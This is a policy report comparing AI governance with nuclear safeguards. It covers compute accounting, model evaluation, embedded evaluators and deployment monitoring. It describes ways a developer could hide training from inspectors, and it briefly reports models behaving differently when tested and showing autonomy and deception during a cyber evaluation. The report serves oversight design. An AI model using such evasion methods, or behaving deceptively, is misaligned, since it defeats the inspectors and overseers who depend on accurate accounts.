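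Deliberate faking is a bigger worry. A dishonest developer might fake a series of saved copies from a training run that never took place. Researchers have found tests that catch the known ways of doing this, but the tests are rules of thumb without proofs, and someone may find a way around them. A developer could also pad its code with pointless operations, or declare nearly the same job twice, to account for chip-hours it spent on something else.

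The repetition would run on what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides help to guard. The inspectors would supply the machines and make sure nobody had tampered with them. The developer would control the building's connections to the outside, so that inspectors could send out an answer such as "pass" or "fail" but not a copy of the model.

### How much an error can hide

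None of these methods would be perfectly accurate, and at the scale of modern data centres even a small percentage error amounts to a lot of computing. The arithmetic below is rough and is this report's own.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold Belfield uses, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The assumed rate is about 40% of an H100's peak speed at a precision commonly used in training, a little below the 50% that Baker and colleagues say training runs commonly achieve. A developer could finish the run in 29 days with 100,000 chips, or in about 289 days with the 10,000 missing chips in the sampling example. By Epoch AI's estimates, the average NVIDIA chip made in 2026 does the work of about four H100s, so roughly 26,000 of them could complete the run in 29 days.

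A million H100s can together perform about 1.26 × 10^28 useful operations in a year. If inspectors could account for those operations to within 3%, the uncertainty would be about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A developer could hide an entire run of the kind inspectors were looking for within that margin. To bring the uncertainty below a single run, inspectors would need to be accurate to about 0.8%, which is smaller than the variation Meta saw between times of day.

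This looks less serious when compared with the same calculation for plutonium. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Figures for an older German plant in Ehinger and Johnson's *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009) imply about 1 kg of plutonium for every 100 kg of fuel. At that rate, Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives 1% of throughput as the expected uncertainty for a plutonium reprocessing plant. One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Because the 1% is a standard deviation, the annual accounts would be off by more than 80 kg about one year in three even if no plutonium had been diverted.

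Eight tonnes is the plant's design capacity, not its actual output. SRS Watch's *Japan’s Efforts to Stockpile yet more Weapon-Usable Plutonium Suffers Setback* (2023) reports that the operator had just announced another delay to the plant, which was originally due to open in 1997. Still, the IAEA agreed to safeguard Rokkasho knowing that it could not rely on measurement alone, so a margin of error larger than the amount that matters is no reason to give up on compute accounting. However, the 3% figure for compute is only a guess, whereas the nuclear figure comes from operating experience at real plants.

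Closing the accounts more often helps in both cases. Over 30 days, a 3% error on a million chips is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. A developer could still hide a run by doing slightly less than a third of it each month. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent protracted diversion. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of the country's plutonium programme, points out in *Data* that a gap of less than one significant quantity each year could add up to more than one over several years. Accountants can watch for this by keeping a running total of the gaps, because random errors tend to cancel out over time while losses from steady theft add up.

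### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras make the uncertainty left by material accountancy tolerable at a nuclear plant. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* treats accountancy and these measures as complementary, and Japan's government gave its critics much the same answer.

Rokkasho shows how much equipment this can take. Ehinger and Johnson count about 70 surveillance cameras and more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems. Twelve of the cameras are above the ponds where used fuel is stored, and another six are underwater in the unloading bays. Radiation detectors in the canals between them show whether fuel is going in or out. Inspectors verify the material inside the process about every ten days instead of once a month, and send samples to an on-site laboratory. They also helped to calibrate nearly 100 tanks before the plant opened, so that they would not have to rely on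 the operator's figures for how much each one held.

All this is meant to confirm that the plant is operating as declared. If 80 kg of plutonium seems to be missing but every exit has been watched and no seal is broken, a measurement error is the more likely explanation.

Data centres could have cameras and seals too, which would show that nobody had removed chips, bypassed a meter or opened a sensor. But they would not show an undeclared training run. This may be the most important difference between the two kinds of accounting, because a developer can misuse chips without moving them, while anyone diverting plutonium has to move it through a door or a pipe. The product of the training run is a file, which can leave over the same cable as the data centre's other traffic.

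Network sensors and re-running would have to do the job that cameras do at Rokkasho, and employees might help. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in private, because a large hidden run would be difficult to organise without many of them knowing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Whistleblowing needs no new hardware, so it is one of the quickest methods to introduce. It would work less well against a government that used a small, loyal team, and that team could be smaller as more AI research is automated.

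Ehinger and Johnson's main lesson is to plan inspection before anyone builds the plant. At Rokkasho, trapped air was distorting the readings in a key measuring tank, so the operator had to cut metal sheaths away from tubes inside it, at great cost. Much of the monitoring equipment arrived without features to prove its data was genuine, and adding them later was expensive. Baker and colleagues think some sensors could be fitted to chips already in use, but the experience at Rokkasho suggests it would be cheaper to plan for them when designing a data centre.

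### Which methods exist

Little of this equipment is ready. The table's ratings for records, inspections, registers, location checks and on-chip meters are Ansari's. The other entries draw mainly on the open problems that Baker and colleagues list.

| Method | What it would show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Available now, but not for developers that own their data centres |
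| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Available now |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Power sensors | Active hours; perhaps total operations | Coarse detection available; precise accounting needs research |
| Network sensors | Whether data traffic fits the declared job | Suitable devices and the software to analyse their data still needed |
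| Partial re-running | Whether the declared job took place | Early experiments; no complete defence against faking |
| On-chip meters | Operations performed | No working prototype |

On-chip meters would make much of the estimation unnecessary, since each chip would count its own operations. H100s already contain such counters, but these were designed for finding faults and can be reached through the chip's control software, so someone determined to cheat might be able to alter the count. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Replacing the chips already in data centres would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

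The methods closest to use are mostly for locating chips, while methods for determining what chips have done mostly need research. An agency that opened tomorrow could therefore keep a register and carry out inspections, but it would depend largely on what developers and cloud companies chose to tell it about how the chips were used.

### Secrets and responsibility

The two jobs also need very different information. A list of data centres and their chips is fairly harmless to share. It might help an enemy choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A declaration of use is far more sensitive because, in their scheme, it would include the model weights, the training code, and the training and user data, which are the most valuable things an AI company has.

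A trusted cluster is meant to let inspectors use this information without removing it from the cluster. If it worked, a body could account for how chips are used without accumulating trade secrets. Until someone has built one and thoroughly tested its security against attack, developers have good reason to object.

Responsibility for how chips are used is also less clear. Many developers rent their chips, so the company that owns a data centre may not know what a customer is training. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report suspected violations. Suspicion would then fall on the reported customer, and a cloud company that failed to report a violation it should have noticed would share the blame.

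### Why the threshold moves

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it gives the model's developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would perform that many operations in 29 days.

In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, if their internal network was fast enough. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found in April 2026 that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking the compute figures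 developers reported.

Regulators would have to keep changing the threshold for a significant quantity of compute, even if they could measure compute perfectly. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is fixed at 8 kg, but Kamel argues in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (2024) that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target".

The threshold has to move both up and down. It has to rise because the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that covers only the largest training run this year would, next year, cover runs a quarter the size of the largest. Regulators who want to supervise only the frontier therefore have to keep raising it. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The AI Act allows changes to the threshold but contains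 no formula for making them.

Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold, so a single threshold cannot both keep up with the frontier and cover a fixed danger. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Regulators who wanted to keep that ability under control would have to lower the threshold, which would then cover many harmless models too.

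Distributed training changes what inspectors can see more than how much compute a run needs. Ten sites could each do a tenth of a 10^26-operation run, and no single cloud company's records would show a run of that size. By early 2026, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly. A chip register still helps, because the chips have to come from somewhere and their owners can be checked even if the chips are spread across many buildings.

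The last difficulty is that a training threshold does not count compute used after training. A model can often give better answers if it works on each question for longer, so a developer can train below the threshold and make up some of the difference in performance when people use the model. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, train a small model on the answers of a large one, or enlarge a model after its initial training. In each case, a final step that falls below the threshold may produce a capable system. Accounting for chip-hours would at least record large-scale use as well as training, but a small deployment could still fall within the margin of error.

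Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments understand new capabilities and can prepare defences before others catch up. Governments that needed more time could restrict chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, at considerable cost. To know how much time they had, they would need to test what the models could do, because they could not infer this from a count of operations.

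## Model evaluation: whether testing can stand apart from the developer

Evaluators give a model tasks, record how well it does, and use the results to judge what it might do when other people use it. AI companies test their own models, and governments, non-profits and specialist firms also test some of them. Whether a separate institution could be responsible for evaluation depends on how much these outside evaluators need from the developer.

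### How an evaluation works

Evaluators need access to the model. They can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. With other models, the developer decides what access to give. It might offer the service that customers use, offer a version without the usual safeguards, or let evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems.

An evaluator who tested only open-weight models would miss the most recent advances in AI. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the cyber abilities of open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind those of the best models. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but warned that open-weight models might not match the latest improvements in two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

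The next step is to choose tasks. Irregular, a private company that tests models' cyber abilities, uses three sets. One contains attacks on real software and hardware, another tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes, and the last contains short, isolated problems. A model may do well on one set and badly on another.

Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They write instructions, supply software tools, and decide how many attempts the model gets and how long it may work on each. Their results apply only to the conditions they tested. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks models could handle with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A model with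 a higher limit might manage longer tasks.

The result of a test also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten has a 70% chance of failing a single attempt and a 34% chance of failing three in a row, so an evaluator in a hurry could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave on a model's safeguards, such as training that makes it refuse harmful requests and separate software that blocks them. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing with them off measures what someone could get after bypassing them or stealing the weights. AISI turns safeguards off in its cyber tests to find the most a model can do, and describes this as common practice.

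Only the developer may have good figures on how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although other safeguards might have blocked some of those.

Finally, someone has to decide what the results mean, usually by comparing them with a threshold. OpenAI wrote its own, under which a model counts as "Critical" for cyber risk if it can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). A test score can't determine how many systems are "many" or what counts as "well-defended". Baker and colleagues add that even if inspectors can verify that a model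 scored below a limit, a separate analysis has to show that the limit addresses the danger governments care about.

### Nuclear measurements and tests of ability

Evaluating a model and measuring a uranium sample are both meant to show how dangerous something is, but a sample's enrichment does not depend on how hard an inspector tries to draw it out. The inspector needs training and a good instrument, and a bad reading may be too high or too low. Laboratories can correct for this by measuring a sample of known composition.

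A careless evaluation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, because the evaluator writes poor instructions or gives up too early. Evaluators also have no reference model whose full ability they know for certain, though they can use an older model for comparison.

The CTBTO's sensors can detect a nuclear explosion in another country, but no signal leaves the site when a model works out a new cyberattack inside a company's test environment. Outsiders may notice the effects once people start using the model, but by then it is too late to test it before release.

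Rost argues that testing a model for ability differs from physical inspection in two ways. First, unlike a nuclear inspector, a model evaluator has to be as capable as the thing being examined. Second, tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost thinks an "IAEA for AI" that did not solve these problems would copy the IAEA's form without the evidence that makes it work.

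The argument about the evaluator's ability is too strong for some tasks. If a model breaks into a simulated network and retrieves a protected file, the evaluator can see that it succeeded without knowing how to do the same. The argument applies better when the evaluator has to judge the quality of an answer, such as a plan for an experiment too dangerous to carry out. Evaluators also need considerable skill to design hard tasks and to notice when a model has failed for a trivial reason.

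The argument that testing cannot show that a model lacks a capability is harder to answer. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts would still fail 12 in a row about 7% of the time. More attempts would reduce that uncertainty, but only for the instructions and tools that the evaluators chose. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

The IAEA cannot rule out a hidden plant, but it can establish that a particular container in a declared store holds less than 8 kg of plutonium. An evaluator cannot establish a similar upper limit on a model's abilities, even when the developer has declared the model and handed it over. Doubt about what might have gone undetected mainly affects the completeness of declarations in safeguards, but in evaluation it also affects their correctness, because a developer's statement that its model cannot do something may be impossible to confirm.

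More disclosure would not necessarily help. Rost compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The program's method is a trade secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the company revealed it. Rost does not think access to a frontier model's weights and training records would be enough for such a reviewer to assess the model. A separate evaluation body would therefore need its own expertise as well as a right of access.

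### The UK's test of two OpenAI models

AISI tests models' cyber ability on ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In its earlier ranges, experts planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026.

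AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest is Zero Energy. It represents a company doing confidential research and took five months to develop, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in. A model therefore had to find its own route.

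AISI ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy and published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, served as a comparison. The table also includes results on the older ranges, which Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. Cooling Tower is a simulated industrial control system.

| Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
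| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The median cost of its runs was $168.

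The conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, had the same head start and still failed every time, the mistake cannot by itself explain why the newer models succeeded.

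### What the test could establish

AISI could establish some important facts without relying on OpenAI's judgement. It had built the network, so it could see for itself whether a model had broken in, and it could run the same test on an older model. But it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models without their safeguards, however good its staff were.

정 reports that the test also did not establish whether the models could evade monitoring or cause damage on a working network. In a real company, security staff might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off. AISI could not infer from the test how often an ordinary customer would get past the safeguards.

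OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical" in early September, three months before AISI published its findings. AISI believes its results support the rating. This outside confirmation is valuable because a company's rating of its own model is otherwise hard to check, but it is different from discovering a danger that the company had missed or concealed.

Irregular, another outside evaluator, reported a less dramatic result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate on attacks against real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The average on tests of a complete attack rose from 27% to 59%.

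Both evaluators found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor. But the results on AISI's range would suggest a jump from no ability to complete reliability, while Irregular's figures suggest a large improvement with many failures remaining. Both may be right, because they measured different things. Both models also did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its medium ones, so the designers' ratings may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for models.

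Tests also go out of date. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Now that one model succeeds every time, evaluators can use the range to distinguish it from a better model only by time and cost. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Building Zero Energy took slightly longer, at five months. An evaluation body therefore needs permanent staff to build new tests, whereas a well-maintained instrument for measuring plutonium can stay in use for years.

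Evaluation can itself create hazards. In another cyber test, with safeguards off and internet access permitted, AISI saw risks from autonomy and deception appear in the real world without specific prompting. It notified GitHub, a platform for software developers that the model had accessed during the test. AISI stressed that the model had not escaped, because the evaluators had deliberately allowed it online. Even so, a body that tests powerful models with their safeguards off needs strong containment, and probably someone to check it.

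### Dividing the work by expertise or stage

Evaluation does fairly well on the object and holder parts of the boundary test. The object is a particular version of a model, and the developer is clearly responsible for it before release. Outsiders can check the result, but only if the developer gives them access. Confidentiality is the weakest point, since evaluators may need an unprotected model, details of its training and knowledge of how its safeguards work.

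A test result is also useful only if people know which model was tested. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, so a test of the earlier version would have been a poor guide to the later one. Baker and colleagues give inspectors two separate jobs, verifying that a model was produced and used as the developer claims and verifying the test results. An evaluator could pass on a short code calculated from the model's weights file, which would let other bodies recognise the same file without seeing its contents. But the code would not show changes to the model's instructions, tools or safeguards.

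One possible boundary is between kinds of expertise. Cyber evaluators can test a model by letting it attack a simulated network. Biology evaluators have to use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, then judge how much these reveal, because they cannot let a model help make a dangerous virus to see whether it can. The two groups need different staff, equipment and security clearances, and each can report its findings without the other's help.

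AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields that include cyber, chemistry and biology. A single institution covering all these fields has to negotiate access only once for each model. If cyber and biology had separate institutions, both would probably ask for the same version without safeguards, and the developer would have to deal with two organisations instead of one.

The split could still work after testing, because a cyber agency can advise organisations on their resilience without holding a copy of the model. The NCSC helped design AISI's harder ranges and then drew its own conclusions for businesses. It judged that the latest models could break into some company networks by themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

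The work could also be divided by stage of development. Testing before release is the easiest to hand to an outsider, because there is a finished version to test and a clear decision for the results to inform. But developers often change models after release, and a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test. According to Rost, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI agree with the agency in advance on which changes are acceptable, and a change outside those limits triggers a new review. A similar rule for general-purpose models would be harder to write, because a small amount of extra training may affect abilities that nobody was trying to change.

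Testing before internal use can catch harm that an evaluator who waited for the release would miss, because a company can use a new model to write its software and do its research for months before customers see it. During training, the model is still changing, and the evidence is mostly saved copies and internal records. At both of these stages, an outsider has to work much more closely with the developer than at release, often inside the company.

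### What national testing bodies can do

AISI is separate from the companies whose models it tests, but it has little authority over them. British ministers set it up in November 2023 without legislation. In April 2026, Rost found that AISI could not block a release or make a company disclose information or change a model. If a company refused access before release, no rule required anyone to tell Parliament or the public. A proposed law would have made evaluation compulsory, but Parliament had not passed it.

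This weakness has little to do with resources. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body. AISI also publishes its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. Rost thinks the software would survive if the institute closed, but points out that having the tools doesn't give anyone the power to act on the results.

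The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It has tested models through voluntary agreements with developers and has no licensing power. When the government has forced a company to withdraw models, it has used export controls. The two countries' institutes planned to work together through an international network, but Rost reports that the United States withdrew from its commitments to joint testing.

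California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and an account of each model's abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Rost notes that California's law also requires incident reports but gives the state no authority over deployment. Beyond these disclosures, Anthropic wants developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, and governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. Under that plan, one body could approve the evaluators while others did the testing, much as forestry certification separates accreditation from audits.

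### Evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and in September 2026 he committed Anthropic to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the essay, he acknowledged a problem with the company's own long reports on its models: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

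Anthropic began working in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

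The first published result shows what embedded evaluators can learn and how little of it they may be able to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which nobody could measure by testing a public model. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, the company said, it could help competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

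Confidentiality does not by itself discredit METR's work, since the IAEA also protects the commercial secrets its inspectors see. But withholding evidence matters more when its meaning is disputed. METR reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. Without seeing that evidence, other experts cannot easily judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

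METR's independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, but those supervisors represent a government agency with legal powers.

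Gyges wrote before METR's team started, and METR's openness about the redactions suggests it can be useful without being a regulator. But the objection about authority still applies, because a company that invites an evaluator in can tell it to leave, and an evaluator that wants to stay may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making such arrangements law. The essay sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Governments could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei had already argued in June that governments should be able to block or reverse a release, according to Axios'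 *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports the proposal's provisions that states remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he considers even the best practices that Anthropic promotes badly inadequate. The proposal is not yet a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

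A law could stop companies from dismissing embedded evaluators at will, but it would not make evaluation a self-contained function. In the September essay, Amodei wanted the same team to check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trained them. People with employee-like access are well placed to do all of this. If three separate institutions handled inspection, incident reporting and evaluation, either each would need its own team in the company or two would have to rely on what the third chose to pass on.

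## Deployment monitoring: whether use can be watched from one place

A nuclear power reactor stays on one site, and one licensed operator runs it. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies that go in and come out, and there is a control room to call if something goes wrong. An AI model can run in thousands of places at once, for companies that have no dealings with one another, and its developer may not know about most of these deployments.

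An evaluator estimates what a model could do, while a deployment monitor tries to find out what people do with it and what it does on its own. The monitor needs the users' prompts (the requests they send to the model), the model's outputs, some idea of who the users are, and reports of any harm. A monitor who finds a problem also needs someone who can stop the service.

### One model in five places

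Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could run in every setting discussed in this section. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, customers could use it from its announcement on 23 October 2026. They reached it through Moonshot's apps or its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and anyone could then download them.

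The table shows who would usually know what about a model in each place.

| Where the model runs | Who can see prompts and outputs | Who knows the user | Who is likely to notice harm | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the harm reaches outsiders | Developer |
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer, from account and payment details | Victims; sometimes the developer | Developer |
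| Cloud reseller | Cloud company, if its contracts allow; perhaps the developer | Cloud company | Victims; sometimes the customer | Cloud company; for a closed model, also the developer |
| Another firm's product | That firm, and often whoever runs the model for it | That firm | Victims; the firm, through complaints | That firm, or its model supplier |
| Private hardware | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Victims | Whoever runs the model |

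Suppose someone wants a model's help to break into a hospital's computers. If that person works for the developer, the company knows the employee's name, can record every prompt and can switch the model off. Outsiders will hear about the attempt only if the company tells them or the attack harms the hospital.

A developer can still read the prompts sent to its public service, but the name on the account may be false. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists classifiers (software that sorts messages into harmless and suspicious), rules, content review and manual analysis as ways it detects misuse. Its investigators also combine evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Combining evidence helps against a user who splits an attack into innocent-looking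 requests, but not if the user sends some of them to another company's model. OpenAI can also take its whole public service offline in an emergency, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

Because misuse is rare, even a very good classifier will mostly raise false alarms. If people hold 100 million conversations with a model and 1,000 of them are dangerous, a classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will raise about 101,000 alarms. Only 990 of them will be real. Whoever sorts the alarms will have to read a lot of innocent people's messages.

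A cloud company that resells the model has its own contracts with customers. It knows who they are and what they pay, but it may have promised not to read their prompts or pass them to the developer. The developer of a closed model can cut off all of the reseller's customers by withdrawing the model, but it can't cut off only the customer who is using it to attack a hospital, because it can't see who that is.

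The model may also be built into another firm's product, such as a bank's customer assistant or a tutoring app. The firm knows its users, but their messages may all reach the model's supplier under the firm's single account, so a thousand people look like one customer. The supplier may therefore be unable to block one person, as the firm can, without blocking the whole firm.

When a model runs on private hardware, only whoever runs it can see how it is used. A hospital attacked with the model's help would know that someone had attacked it, but might never learn that the attacker had used a model, let alone which one.

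A single monitoring body would have to collect records from every company that offers a model, and would still miss private use. The records would include medical questions, legal worries and business plans from an enormous number of people. IAEA inspectors protect the secrets of plant operators, but they learn almost nothing about the households that use the electricity. In AI deployment, much of the confidential information belongs to users, who are not party to the agreement between the developer and the inspector.

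### Why published weights have no nuclear parallel

The nearest nuclear equivalent to published weights is a published bomb design. Sastry and colleagues argue that publishing a design weakens control much less. People can copy a design as easily as a model file, but past cases of proliferation suggest that design information is often not enough to produce a weapon. A state also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone who downloads model weights already has the product of the expensive stage, training, and needs only moderate skill to use it.

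Running a large model still takes hardware. TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At four bits each, a common compressed form, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 H100s. Those chips would cost about $540,000 at the $30,000 per chip implied by Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could. Others could rent the machines, and the cloud company would then at least have the customer's name and billing records. But 18 chips are far too few to attract an inspector looking for frontier training runs, and compute accounting would at best reveal use on a much larger scale.

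K3.1 Pro also shows how suddenly a developer can lose control of a model. For nearly two weeks, before the model could be downloaded, Moonshot could block a user or fix a fault for everyone at once. It can still do this for people who use its own service, but not for anyone running a downloaded copy. A nuclear regulator that finds a fault in a reactor design can order its licensed operators to shut their reactors down. Moonshot has no list of the people running copies of its model, and it could not make them comply with such an order even if it did.

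Moonshot did take one precaution that remains in the downloaded file. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3.

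The company aimed to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and by its own count it succeeded, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. The result is less reassuring when judged by what users can now do without supervision, because the filter removed only about a tenth of the hacking ability the test measured, and the released model was still more than twice as successful as Kimi K3. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing material back in.

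A monitoring body also cannot assume that open-weight models are too weak to matter. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. General scores are weak evidence about any particular danger, but these suggest that people can now run something close to a leading model where nobody monitors its use.

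### The case for open weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI use harder to see. People who can't get a model through an approved channel may turn to unapproved tools, foreign suppliers or smuggled chips, and regulators would then see even less of that use than they do now. Most countries can't train a frontier model. Only 39 have public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that cloud companies use to serve customers, and only 30 of those countries have regions that offer the chips AI needs. Without downloadable models, governments and companies elsewhere would have to send their data to foreign providers.

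Gomes also points out that closed models share some of the weaknesses people criticise in open ones. In one study, researchers removed a closed OpenAI model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and used a service that let OpenAI's customers train its models further.

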